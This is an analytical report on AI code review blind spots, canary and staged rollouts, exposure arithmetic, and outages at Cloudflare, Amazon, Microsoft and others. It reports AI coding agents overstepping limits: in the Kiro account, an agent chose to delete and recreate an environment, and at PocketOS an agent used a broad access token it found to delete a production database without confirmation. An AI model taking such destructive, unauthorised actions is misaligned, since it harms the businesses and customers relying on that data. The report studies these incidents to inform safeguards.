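More AI reviews may not make up for a missing human reviewer. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0% of the bugs that people found after the merge. When another agent combined three separate reviews by the same model, the figure rose to 53.6%. Three reviews that missed bugs independently would have caught about 87% (1 − 0.51³).

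Five reviews did no better than three, and combining reviews from three different models gave 52.8%. Part of the shortfall may come from the agent that combined the reviews, which could have discarded correct findings or ranked them below the top five. But the shortfall is so large that the reviews must have missed many of the same bugs, even when the models came from different companies.

One possible reason is that AI reviewers have a blind spot for code written by AI. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, tested this on 56 security flaws in code from real conversations with ChatGPT. Users had pasted in the code with 25 of the flaws, and the AI had written the code with the other 31. In September 2025, three models had to find them:

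| Model | Found in users' code | Found in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22 of 25 (88%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |
| GPT-5 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

Belozerov and colleagues conclude that the models did slightly better on human-written code. That is true of the two GPT models, but Claude did better on AI-written code. Together, the three found nearly equal shares of the flaws in human-written code (83%) and AI-written code (81%). The gap was wider for repairs, at 83% and 76%.

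The sample is so small that one or two flaws would change the result. The AI-written code came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some of the users' code could also have come from an AI. The researchers also told the models to look for security problems. An earlier test with GPT-4o found a much larger gap, with the model detecting 80% of flaws in users' code and 45% in AI-written code, but it covered only 32 flaws. The study gives little reason to think that recent models are much worse at reviewing AI-written code than users' code.

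A better-supported explanation is that reviewers rely on the same misleading information. In one task from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model that Yang and colleagues examined approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition should do, and the models accepted this without checking whether the condition did it. In another case, Claude Opus 5 judged the rest of the file against the faulty line.

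Coding agents usually write these comments and descriptions themselves. If the refund agent writes "limits refunds to the amount paid" above its check, every AI reviewer reads the same false comment, whichever company made the reviewer's model. A human reviewer may believe it too.

AI reviewers can also lack the same knowledge. Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 changes from two private repositories at a large company, and detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the fall. The private code can't have been in the models' training data, and judging it often required knowledge of the company's own systems.

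SRLabs, a security consultancy, likewise considers business logic the most serious gap, because AI review tools have trouble working out a system's invariants. If only the accountant knows the refund limit, an AI reviewer can't check the code or the tests against it.

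## How a mistake spreads after deployment, and how to limit it

Once a mistake has passed every check, the number of customers it affects depends on how much traffic the new version handles and how long the mistake stays live.

### Calculating exposure

Exposure is the number of operations a mistake affects before someone stops it:

X = R × s × q × T

R is the number of operations per hour, s is the share of traffic on the new version, q is the share of that version's operations that trigger the fault, and T is the number of hours until someone detects and repairs the fault.

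Suppose the shop has grown into a marketplace with a million operations an hour, counting page views, orders, payments and refunds. If the code runs on full traffic and 1 in 2,000 operations is a refund above the limit, the marketplace issues 500 excessive refunds an hour. If the code goes live at 9:00 and the repair goes live at 15:30, the total is 3,250. At $10 too much each, as when a customer gets $90 back on an $80 order, the marketplace loses $32,500.

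The team can choose s before the release, but q depends on the fault and T depends mostly on monitoring. Google's *Canarying Releases* applies the same reasoning to a version that fails 20% of its requests. If that version receives 5% of traffic, it causes only 1% of all requests to fail.

### What a canary release can detect

On 1% of traffic, the new version handles 10,000 operations an hour and makes about five excessive refunds instead of 500. That limits the damage, but it also gives the team fewer chances to notice the fault. The probability that the fault occurs at least once in n operations is

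1 − (1 − q)^n

If a mistake has a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring in each operation, a canary release needs about 6,000 operations to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. At 10,000 operations an hour, that takes 36 minutes. A ten-minute canary at the same rate has only a 57% chance.

If a rare fault affects a fraction q of operations, the canary needs about 3/q operations for a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once. For a fault in 1 of 20,000 operations, that would take six hours at 10,000 canary operations an hour. At a small company with 1,000 operations an hour, a 1% canary gets only ten, so even a fault in 1 of 2,000 would take 25 days to reach 95%. The company would have to put far more of its traffic on the new version to find such faults sooner.

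One occurrence may not be enough to detect the fault either. Suppose the fault crashes the request, and 1 in 1,000 requests already fails for other reasons. The canary then has about 15 failures an hour instead of 10, but chance alone produces 15 or more in about one hour out of 12. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* therefore recommends using a 1% canary to look for obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, rather than subtle changes.

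The calculation also assumes that the fault occurs at a steady rate from the start, which is wrong for the refund mistake. Partial refunds are new, so on the first morning no order has had one before. The limit matters only when a customer returns a second item, perhaps a week later, after a 36-minute canary has ended. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. For refunds, that could mean the marketplace's whole return period.

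### Failures that look like successes

When code crashes, the server normally returns an error code such as 500, which monitoring software can count. The refund function returns a success code in the usual time but pays out too much, so alarms for errors and slow responses won't go off even if the canary runs for a month.

*Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare's release system decides whether to reverse a software update. In the example given, the system measures the share of requests that returned a 500 error over ten minutes, and the limit is 0.1%. A mistake that only caused excessive refunds wouldn't change that share. A crash in 1 of 2,000 requests would add only 0.05 percentage points, so the share could stay under the limit if the service rarely failed otherwise.

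Other standard measurements have the same gap. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guidance for a widely used release tool, recommends starting with response time, errors and saturation (how close a system is to its capacity). Teams have to add any measurements specific to their business. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* counts a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error, but adds that only end-to-end tests can detect such errors. For refunds, such a test would buy something in the live shop, request two refunds and check how much money came back.

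A faulty canary can look healthier than the version it replaces. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe outages at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, after a new version changed the format of shared data. The old version couldn't read the new format and failed, so the canary had fewer errors. A system that only compared the two versions would have promoted the release that caused the problem.

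### Cloudflare's outage in November 2025

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 shows how fast a fault can spread when s is 100% from the start. The company's software for routing web traffic reads a file of traits that help a machine-learning model recognise bots. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, and the query that builds this file began to return duplicate rows. The file doubled in size and exceeded the software's limit of 200 traits, which crashed the software. The fault came from an old assumption about which tables would be visible to the query, not from AI.

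The first customers got errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, and the last services at 17:06. Detection took three minutes, so diagnosis and repair took up nearly all of T.

The diagnosis was slow partly because the network kept failing and recovering, which looked like an attack. This happened because the database rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only the parts of the database with the new permissions produced a bad file. The company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to go down, which made an attack seem more likely.

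The same file caused both an obvious failure and a silent one. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its routing software, and customers on the new version got error pages. Those on the old version got no errors, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away real people. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, saw from outside that many Cloudflare-dependent services were returning errors within minutes, but a monitor that counts error codes would have missed the wrong scores.

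### How the damage grows

Exposure includes only the operations that the faulty code handles directly. The damage can extend beyond those operations. For example, data can stay wrong after a rollback.

Some customers have Cloudflare announce their blocks of internet addresses, which tells other networks where to send traffic for those addresses. On 20 February 2026, a new clean-up job was supposed to delete the blocks that customers no longer wanted. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the job left a value empty in its request, so the server returned every block instead of only those awaiting deletion. The job had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks by the time an engineer stopped it, 50 minutes after it started.

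Stopping the job did not bring the blocks back. Some customers could restore theirs from a control panel, but for about 300 blocks the job had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers needed another four hours and 17 minutes to restore everything, about five times as long as the job had run. (Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline adds up to an hour less.)

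Other services can also act on wrong data before anyone corrects it. If the marketplace deducts refunds from what it pays sellers, an excessive refund means the seller is paid too little, and correcting the refund record doesn't change a payment already sent. Failures can also spread between services. During the November outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their Cloudflare settings because the login page depended on another tool that had failed.

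T also gets longer when other code depends on the mistake. For example, if a store credit feature calls the faulty refund function, reverting that function could break store credit, so the engineers have to write a new fix instead.

Finally, a fault may do nothing until a rare load or input triggers it. On a normal day, two support workers' refunds of the same order might almost never collide, but a slow database after a holiday sale would make collisions more likely. Google warns that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet hour may miss them. For such a fault, q in the exposure formula stays close to zero for months and then jumps when R is also at its highest.

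### Finding the cause among many releases

When errors rise just after a release, engineers suspect that release. That inference is less reliable when releases come every few minutes. A company that makes 240 evenly spaced releases a day would make 65 in the six and a half hours of the refund example.

Even a short delay between a faulty change and the first errors can lead engineers to blame the wrong release. In November, 23 minutes passed between Cloudflare's database change and the first errors. At ten releases an hour, about four others would have gone live in that time, and rolling back the latest one would not have fixed the problem.

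Google strongly advises running one canary at a time because overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements. If each takes 36 minutes, a team can run only 40 a day. To release 240 changes a day, it could cut each canary to six minutes, but then the fault that affects 1 in 2,000 operations has only a 39% chance of appearing. It could put six changes in each release, which leaves more code to search when something fails. It could also run six canaries at once, against Google's advice.

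Overlapping releases are already normal at some companies. In one week in 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the system that runs its customers' code, often in parallel. Measuring each version separately helps engineers tell them apart. But if the versions share a database, one can write bad data that makes another fail when reading it. Recording which version handled each refund would help, since an engineer could then look for the earliest version that handled an excessive one.

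### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the team increases s step by step. For example, a release might get 1% of traffic for an hour, 10% for another hour, and then all of it. If nobody notices the refund fault for six and a half hours, the three stages produce 5, 50 and 2,250 excessive refunds. The total of 2,305 is only 29% below the 3,250 that an immediate release would produce. If someone notices within the first hour, the total is at most about five. Nearly all the benefit depends on detecting the fault before the last stage.

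Canaries are best at catching crashes and large slowdowns. Dauginis and Chen report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases at CloudKitchens in the third quarter of 2025, though they don't claim that every one would have harmed customers. The first version of their canary system most often caught slow responses, failed requests and crashes. The navigation company Waze had earlier estimated, in Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, that canaries could prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice.

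The size of the first stage, or canary, matters even when rollback is quick. At 1,000 orders a minute, a broken release on 5% of traffic could affect 150 CloudKitchens customers in three minutes. The number of machines running each service used to limit how small the company could make the canary. If a service had two machines and the canary added two more, one with the old code and one with the new, the new code received at least 25% of traffic. CloudKitchens now sets the share in the software that distributes requests, so the canary can be much smaller.

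Staged rollouts also have to cover every kind of change. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company already released software to its employees first and then to growing shares of customers, and automatically reversed bad releases. Configuration changes such as the November file skipped both safeguards and reached the whole network within seconds. After a second outage on 5 December, Cloudflare began a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" and prioritised it over all other work.

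Cloudflare completed the programme in spring 2026. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages and reverses them if measurements get worse. Software that can't read a new file now keeps using the last one that worked. If there is no such file, the software either lets traffic through with reduced functionality or blocks it, depending on what engineers decided in advance. Cloudflare says that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is credible for a fault that crashes software immediately, but it is the company's own assessment of a problem it already knew about.

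Staging can't contain every failure. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a hardware fault in Dallas, rather than a release, caused errors for about 20 minutes, and that a fault in some security certificates returned within a week of first appearing.

The first group to receive an update also has to use the part of the product that changed. Cloudflare sends some updates to free customers first, which makes sense for software that all customers depend on. If a marketplace offered partial refunds first to employees who rarely return anything, it would learn very little about the refund limit.

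### Feature flags and automatic rollback

A feature flag lets a team turn off partial refunds in seconds without removing the other changes in the same release. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says flags and close monitoring are among the practices that helped raise its output. But someone still has to know that the refunds are wrong and which flag controls them.

Flags also multiply the states a program can be in. Ten independent on/off flags have 1,024 combinations, more than a team is likely to test. Anthropic's engineers added nearly 200 flags during their two-week sprint and had removed more than half of them by the end, according to Help Net Security.

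Turning something off can cause an outage, as the December incident showed. Cloudflare (2025) was gradually raising a memory limit to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a web framework. An internal testing tool didn't support the new limit, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that updated the whole network within a minute. They had used this kind of switch before, but never on this type of rule. Turning the tool off triggered a bug that had gone undetected for many years, and for about 25 minutes the outage affected customers accounting for 28% of the company's HTTP traffic.

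A team could reduce this risk by testing its switches in advance and, when there is no emergency, using them in stages. In an emergency, the choice is harder because a staged shutdown leaves the original fault running for longer.

Automatic rollback saves the time a person needs to investigate and decide. At CloudKitchens, finding and reversing a bad release by hand could take over an hour. The company's system now starts some machines with the new code and some with the old, and compares their measurements. It reverses the release if a difference is too large to be chance.

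The main drawback of automatic rollback is false alarms. If the system runs 50 independent checks on every release and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will reverse about 39% of good releases. CloudKitchens had a similar problem when any failed check caused a rollback. Now only proven checks can cause one, while newer checks alert an engineer or just record the result.

Brahmbhatt and colleagues test their checks on data from past incidents to see how quickly the checks would have reacted. This is useful for adjusting limits, but it can't show how the system would respond to a fault that the recorded measurements don't capture, such as a payment error returned with a success code.

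### Business totals and payment records

Monitoring business totals can reveal mistakes that error rates miss. If a retry fault doubled every refund, the hourly refund total would double and an alarm could go off within the hour. The missing refund limit is harder to detect. Suppose the marketplace normally makes 20,000 refunds an hour at an average of $40, or $800,000 in total. If the fault adds 500 overpayments of $10, the total rises by $5,000, or about 0.6%, which ordinary hourly variation would hide.

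A better measure is the number of orders on which refunds exceed the payment. That number should always be zero, so one such order is enough to trigger an alarm. The team has to know the rule before it can count violations, but a live count doesn't have to be compared with an old version and works at any traffic level.

Dauginis and Chen recommend tracking business operations from start to finish across several services. They measure whether each operation finishes, how long it takes and how many go through. This tracking would catch a checkout page that works while the service behind it rejects every order. It wouldn't catch a wrong amount unless the team also measured amounts.

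Reconciliation compares the shop's records with the payment provider's. It works well for the lost reply, where the shop has recorded one $30 refund but the provider has paid $60. It can miss the broken limit, because both sets of records show $90 in refunds on the $80 order. To catch that, the comparison must also include the original payment.

Reconciliation also comes late. If it runs once a night, a fault in code serving all traffic could cause up to 12,000 excessive refunds before the first comparison, or up to 120 if the code serves only 1% of traffic. A team could therefore keep new payment code on a small share of traffic until at least one reconciliation has finished, even if every technical measurement looks normal after 36 minutes.

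### Database changes that the team can undo

Sometimes a rollback makes things worse. Before the shop offered partial refunds, its code marked an order as refunded and refused any further refund. Suppose the new version stores refund amounts in a new column and doesn't set the old mark after a partial refund. If a customer has received $30 on an $80 order and the team then rolls back, the order has no mark, so the old code allows a full refund and the customer can end up with $110.

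To avoid this, the team could add the new column but keep the old mark working. The new version would set the mark after every partial refund. After a rollback, the old code would then block a second refund and pass the customer to a support worker, which is inconvenient but doesn't lose money. The team would delete the old mark only in a later release, once it no longer expected to return to the earlier version.

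Keeping old columns doesn't help if a program overwrites or deletes the values in them. In *AI code quality*, Hall (2026) recommends a separate authorization and a rehearsed recovery for any deployment that changes stored data. A rehearsal might show, for example, that yesterday's backup would restore the refund records but erase today's orders. The team would then know to keep a log of each change so it could correct individual records.

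Tuber and Trumic describe two protections that Cloudflare planned after the February incident. The company would take snapshots of the address data before applying it to the network, so that engineers could restore one customer or all of them to a working state. It would also add a circuit breaker, which stops a process that makes changes too quickly or too broadly. A breaker could have stopped a job withdrawing hundreds of address blocks, but a refund fault that adds 0.6% to the total would probably not trip one.

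The clean-up job was part of Code Orange and was meant to replace a risky manual task. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take, but not a job that changed customers' data by itself. New safety tools therefore need staged releases and recovery plans too.

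### Pausing releases

Some teams stop releasing new features when failures exceed an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept. A marketplace that handles a million operations an hour and aims for 99.9% of them to succeed can have 720,000 failures in 30 days. If it uses up that budget early, engineers work on reliability until failures are back within the budget.

Monitoring would record the 3,250 excessive refunds as successes, so they would use none of that budget. Even if someone counted them as failures, they would use less than 0.5% of it. A business that wants such mistakes to halt releases needs a separate budget for them, measured in money lost or rules broken. For refunds above the amount paid, that budget could reasonably be zero.

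How much a pause helps depends on where incidents come from. Google attributes most of its incidents to new software or configuration, and CloudKitchens traced well over 75% of its outages to bad deployments before it introduced canaries. Intercom says most of its largest outages came from causes other than changes to product code, such as infrastructure problems, unexpected customer behaviour and failures at other companies. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Google includes configuration, while Intercom refers only to product code and its largest outages.

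After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. A pause like this keeps new faults out but doesn't remove those already in production, so the team has to exempt urgent repairs.

Pausing releases also creates a backlog if agents keep writing code. At 80 changes a day, five working days without releases leave 400 changes waiting. The team would have to release them in small batches, since any new fault would otherwise have 400 possible causes.

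## What incidents and delivery statistics show

After an outage, engineers can usually work out which change caused it and how long the repair took. Deciding whether to blame AI is harder. An agent may have written the faulty code, changed the running system directly or given an engineer bad advice, and people who count AI incidents disagree about which of these to include.

### Amazon's outage in December 2025

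One such disagreement concerns Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, went down. The Financial Times later reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is normally the servers and settings a program runs on.

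Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customer asked about the outage.

The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. Overly broad permissions would explain why an agent could delete one, but not why it would. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

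If the Financial Times account is right, the agent acted directly on a running system, so better review of pull requests would not have prevented the incident. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production. The review adds a delay, which makes sense for deletions because rebuilding what an agent deleted can take far longer than a colleague's check.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

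Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report on Amazon's 10 March meeting about them. A document prepared for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the newspaper, which had seen both versions. The deletion may have been meant to hide an embarrassing finding or to remove an unsupported claim.

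Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems let an engineer's mistake do more damage than it should have.

At least four things went wrong in that incident: the wiki was out of date, the tool relied on it, the engineer acted on the tool's advice, and no safeguard limited the effects. If any one of these had not happened, the incident would probably have been smaller or avoided altogether. Amazon mainly blames the lack of a safeguard, while a critic of AI tools could fairly blame the tool's reliance on the wiki, so they could classify the incident differently even if they agreed on every fact.

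Amazon's internal figures suggest that the worst damage that week had little to do with AI. NDTV describes two of the outages, citing documents obtained by Business Insider. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process.

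The 5 March outage lasted about six hours, so Amazon lost an average of roughly 17,500 orders a minute. Even a slow approval would have done very little harm by comparison. The change also shows that code can bypass review without being written by AI, because a person can skip the process.

Amazon and the press also disagree about what the company did next. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this, but NDTV reports that the company began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, with extra documentation and two reviewers for each change. Amazon's denial and NDTV's report could both be true if the new rules cover every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped write it.

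Disputed reports can later be counted as data. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, attributes the outages to poorly reviewed AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both claims. The page labels its summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view, but a researcher who only counts entries would record an outage caused by AI code.

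### The database deletion at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

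Railway, the company that hosted the database, confirms the main points. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token (a password for programs) on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a command to delete the storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately.

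Nobody had proposed a change to the code, so there was no pull request to review. The damage came nine seconds after the agent's decision, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. A person watching the agent's screen would hardly have had time to read the command. Only limits set beforehand, such as a token with narrower permissions or a delayed deletion, could have helped.

The data was lost quickly because of Railway's interface, and a person sending the same command could have lost it just as quickly. The agent contributed by treating deletion as a reasonable repair. It later wrote an apology listing the safety rules it had broken, but this is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model writes such an explanation on request, after the event. Railway's account of the command and the token is more reliable.

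The backups seemed to be gone too, and Crane first reported losing three months of reservations. Railway also keeps separate copies for disaster recovery and recovered the data within about two days. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs and to the backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on its role in the deletion.

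### The outages of November 2026

Seven months later, many people suspected AI of causing a series of outages, though this time with little evidence. On 12 November, Microsoft 365 users around the world lost access to their email. The next day, a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departing flights across the country for more than four hours. Problems at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) followed within days.

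The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft added that its outage did not come from "AI / agents". El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company's later analysis also ruled out the use of AI tools. Microsoft's earlier wording might have left open whether an engineer had used an AI assistant to write the faulty code.

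Microsoft's slow release did not expose the fault. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, described the sequence in a post covered by ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). In July, Microsoft began installing a fix on its gateways, the servers that pass users' traffic to services such as email. The fix spread in stages over several weeks, then ran worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble. It contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under certain loads. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used different traffic and machines with fewer cores.

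Three conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat service, to the gateways that also handled email. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was offline for another reason, so each remaining server carried about 16% more traffic. Traffic then rose to its usual peak during the American working day. When servers began to fail, the system sent their traffic to the others, which made those more likely to fail too. In less than two hours, the defect had spread across the fleet, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

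A longer canary release would have helped little, because for months almost none of the operations triggered the fault, however much traffic the new version handled. To find the defect beforehand, engineers would have had to test the newer machines under this kind of load.

The change's age also slowed the repair. Microsoft's normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a defect from months earlier, and the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Engineers took three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic. They first reversed the faulty change 15 hours after the outage began, on part of the capacity. Each server needed two restarts, and some came back only to fail again under the built-up traffic.

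Microsoft wants to deploy urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detecting a problem, according to Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, which cites internal memos seen by Reuters. An earlier fix had taken five to six days to reach every region. Faster deployment would shorten repairs but leave only minutes for a canary release to catch a faulty fix, like the one that introduced the November defect.

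The other organizations gave unrelated explanations. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that the FAA's trouble began with a router that flooded the network while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. It is unusual to have so many outages in a few days, but the timing doesn't establish a common cause. By one researcher's count, described in TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026), this was probably the worst run since one in August 2013 that had nothing to do with coding agents.

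AI may still have contributed indirectly by finding flaws that people then had to fix. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to a security patch. AI had recently helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use, and Clayton said some systems did not restart properly after the repairs. Patching has also increased. Microsoft's November 2026 security release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier.

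Someone has to test and deploy each of these repairs, often in a hurry because attackers may exploit the flaw first. An AI system can therefore add to reviewers' load without writing any of the code. The Observer opinion piece argues that this pressure contributed to some of the November outages, but its author has no inside knowledge of them and admits to not knowing for certain what caused any of them.

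### Incidents per change and incidents per month

These cases can't show how often agents' mistakes cause outages, because the press reports only the largest or strangest. Delivery statistics cover more companies, but many of them don't separate incidents per month, which measure how often customers are affected, from incidents per change, which measure how risky each change is.

Honeycomb, the monitoring company, reports that its incidents grew about in line with its merges, so each merge was about as likely to cause an incident as before. Customers may still notice a difference, because four times as many merges at the same risk bring four times as many incidents. The service gets worse unless those incidents become shorter or milder.

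DORA's 2025 survey suggests that the risk per deployment may also be rising. It associated AI adoption with higher throughput and higher instability. More deployments alone wouldn't raise the change failure rate, one of DORA's measures of instability, because it is a share of deployments. A year earlier, DORA had also associated AI adoption with higher instability, but with slightly lower throughput.

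But these are survey answers, and respondents have to estimate how often deployments fail. Someone who deals with a failure every few days instead of every two weeks may report a higher share of failed deployments even if the share is the same. The survey also compares people and teams that differ in other ways. For example, a team with a fragile system and a lot of overdue work might adopt agents sooner than one whose work is going well.

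Logs do not depend on people's memory, but they record only what a system can detect. CircleCI's records, for example, mostly show builds and tests that failed before the code reached customers, and a failed test can mean that the checks work.

### Figures that people credit to DORA

Three other figures appear often in discussions of agents and incidents: 98% more merged pull requests, 91% longer reviews and 242% more incidents per pull request. Many articles credit some of them to DORA, but they seem to come from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Faros uses telemetry, data that its customers' development tools record automatically. Telemetry is a more plausible source for these figures than a survey, because few people could say from memory how many incidents their company has per pull request.

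Faros measures its own customers, who are probably larger than the average company and more interested in measurement, so the figures may not apply as well elsewhere. It also sells a product that helps managers find the problems these figures describe. Neither fact makes the figures wrong, but readers who think they come from DORA will mistake them for independent research.

A rise of 242% means 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request. It's hard to know how serious that is without the starting rate. A company that went from 1 incident per 1,000 pull requests to 3.4 would show the same rise as one that went from 50 per 1,000 to about 170.

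The increases in merges and in incidents per merge can be multiplied only if both figures describe the same teams over the same period, and few people who quote them check this. If merges nearly doubled and each was 3.4 times as likely to cause an incident, total incidents would rise almost sevenfold. A rise that large would be so disruptive that most of the affected companies would surely have noticed it without telemetry.

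Pull request size also affects the ratio. Suppose the shop's engineers merge 300 pull requests a month and have three incidents, or one per 100. With the same code and the same three incidents, the ratio would double to two per 100 if agents used 150 larger pull requests, and fall to 0.5 per 100 if they used 600 smaller ones. A team whose pull requests have changed in size should therefore also count incidents per month and, if possible, per line of code.

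The 91% rise in review time may likewise include waiting, in which case it doesn't show that people spend longer reading.

### Why incident counts rise

Even a reliable rise in incidents could have several causes. Suppose the shop merges 200 changes a month and records two incidents. It then adopts agents, and the number of changes rises to 800:

| What happens after the shop adopts agents | Incidents per month | Incidents per 100 changes |
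|---|---|---|
| Only the number of changes rises | 8 | 1 |
| Changes are also twice as likely to contain a serious mistake | 16 | 2 |
| Checks also miss twice as many of the mistakes | 16 | 2 |
| Staff also record twice as many of the failures | 16 | 2 |

The incident counts separate the first row from the other three but can't be used to distinguish those three from each other. To do that, the shop also needs to know how many mistakes its tests and reviewers caught before the merge. Suppose every 100 changes used to contain four serious mistakes, of which the checks caught three. If the changes become riskier and contain eight, the same checks catch six and miss two. If the changes stay the same but review weakens and the checks catch only two, they also miss two, so the number of incidents is the same.

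Better reporting would not change the number of mistakes caught before the merge. It would mostly add small incidents to the record, because staff already recorded the large ones, so total downtime would rise much less than the number of incidents.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Figures from GitLab and Anthropic clearly show that the number of changes has grown. The evidence that agents' changes are riskier is mixed. CodeRabbit found more problems in AI-assisted pull requests, but the comparison of merged changes in popular Python projects found no excess of bugs. Salesforce's data on large changes suggest that review has weakened. Reporting may also have improved at companies that now watch their agents closely, though this is harder to measure.

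A comparison of Amazon's incidents before and after it adopted AI tools couldn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of layoffs. According to Amazon's internal document, the trend in incidents began in the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg reports that the company laid off roughly 14,000 corporate workers that October and another 16,000 in January. If some of them knew how older systems worked, their departure could have led to more mistakes with or without AI, though nothing in the published accounts shows that it did.

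A fairer comparison would look at changes that agents and people made to the same systems in the same months. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026), says the standard for AI code should be the human error rate. That is right for a single change, but Mueller also warns that if large cloud companies all rely on the same coding platform, the same mistake could appear at several of them. Human errors are less likely to coincide, so agents could pose more risk even at the same error rate.

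Even a comparison within one company has a selection problem. Engineers may give agents routine work and keep the payment system for themselves, which would make agents look safer than they are. A company could reduce this bias by randomly assigning suitable tasks to agents or people and tracking the results for several months. It would have to count silent faults as well as outages, and several months might still be too short to reveal a defect like Microsoft's.

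### Surveys of AI-caused outages

Some companies that sell testing, monitoring or review tools ask customers whether AI-generated code has caused an outage. These surveys can show what engineers worry about, but they measure risk poorly. Respondents have to know what caused the outage, and the Amazon incidents show that even people with access to the internal documents can disagree about the cause. People who have just bought an AI coding tool may also remember its failures differently from people who opposed buying it.

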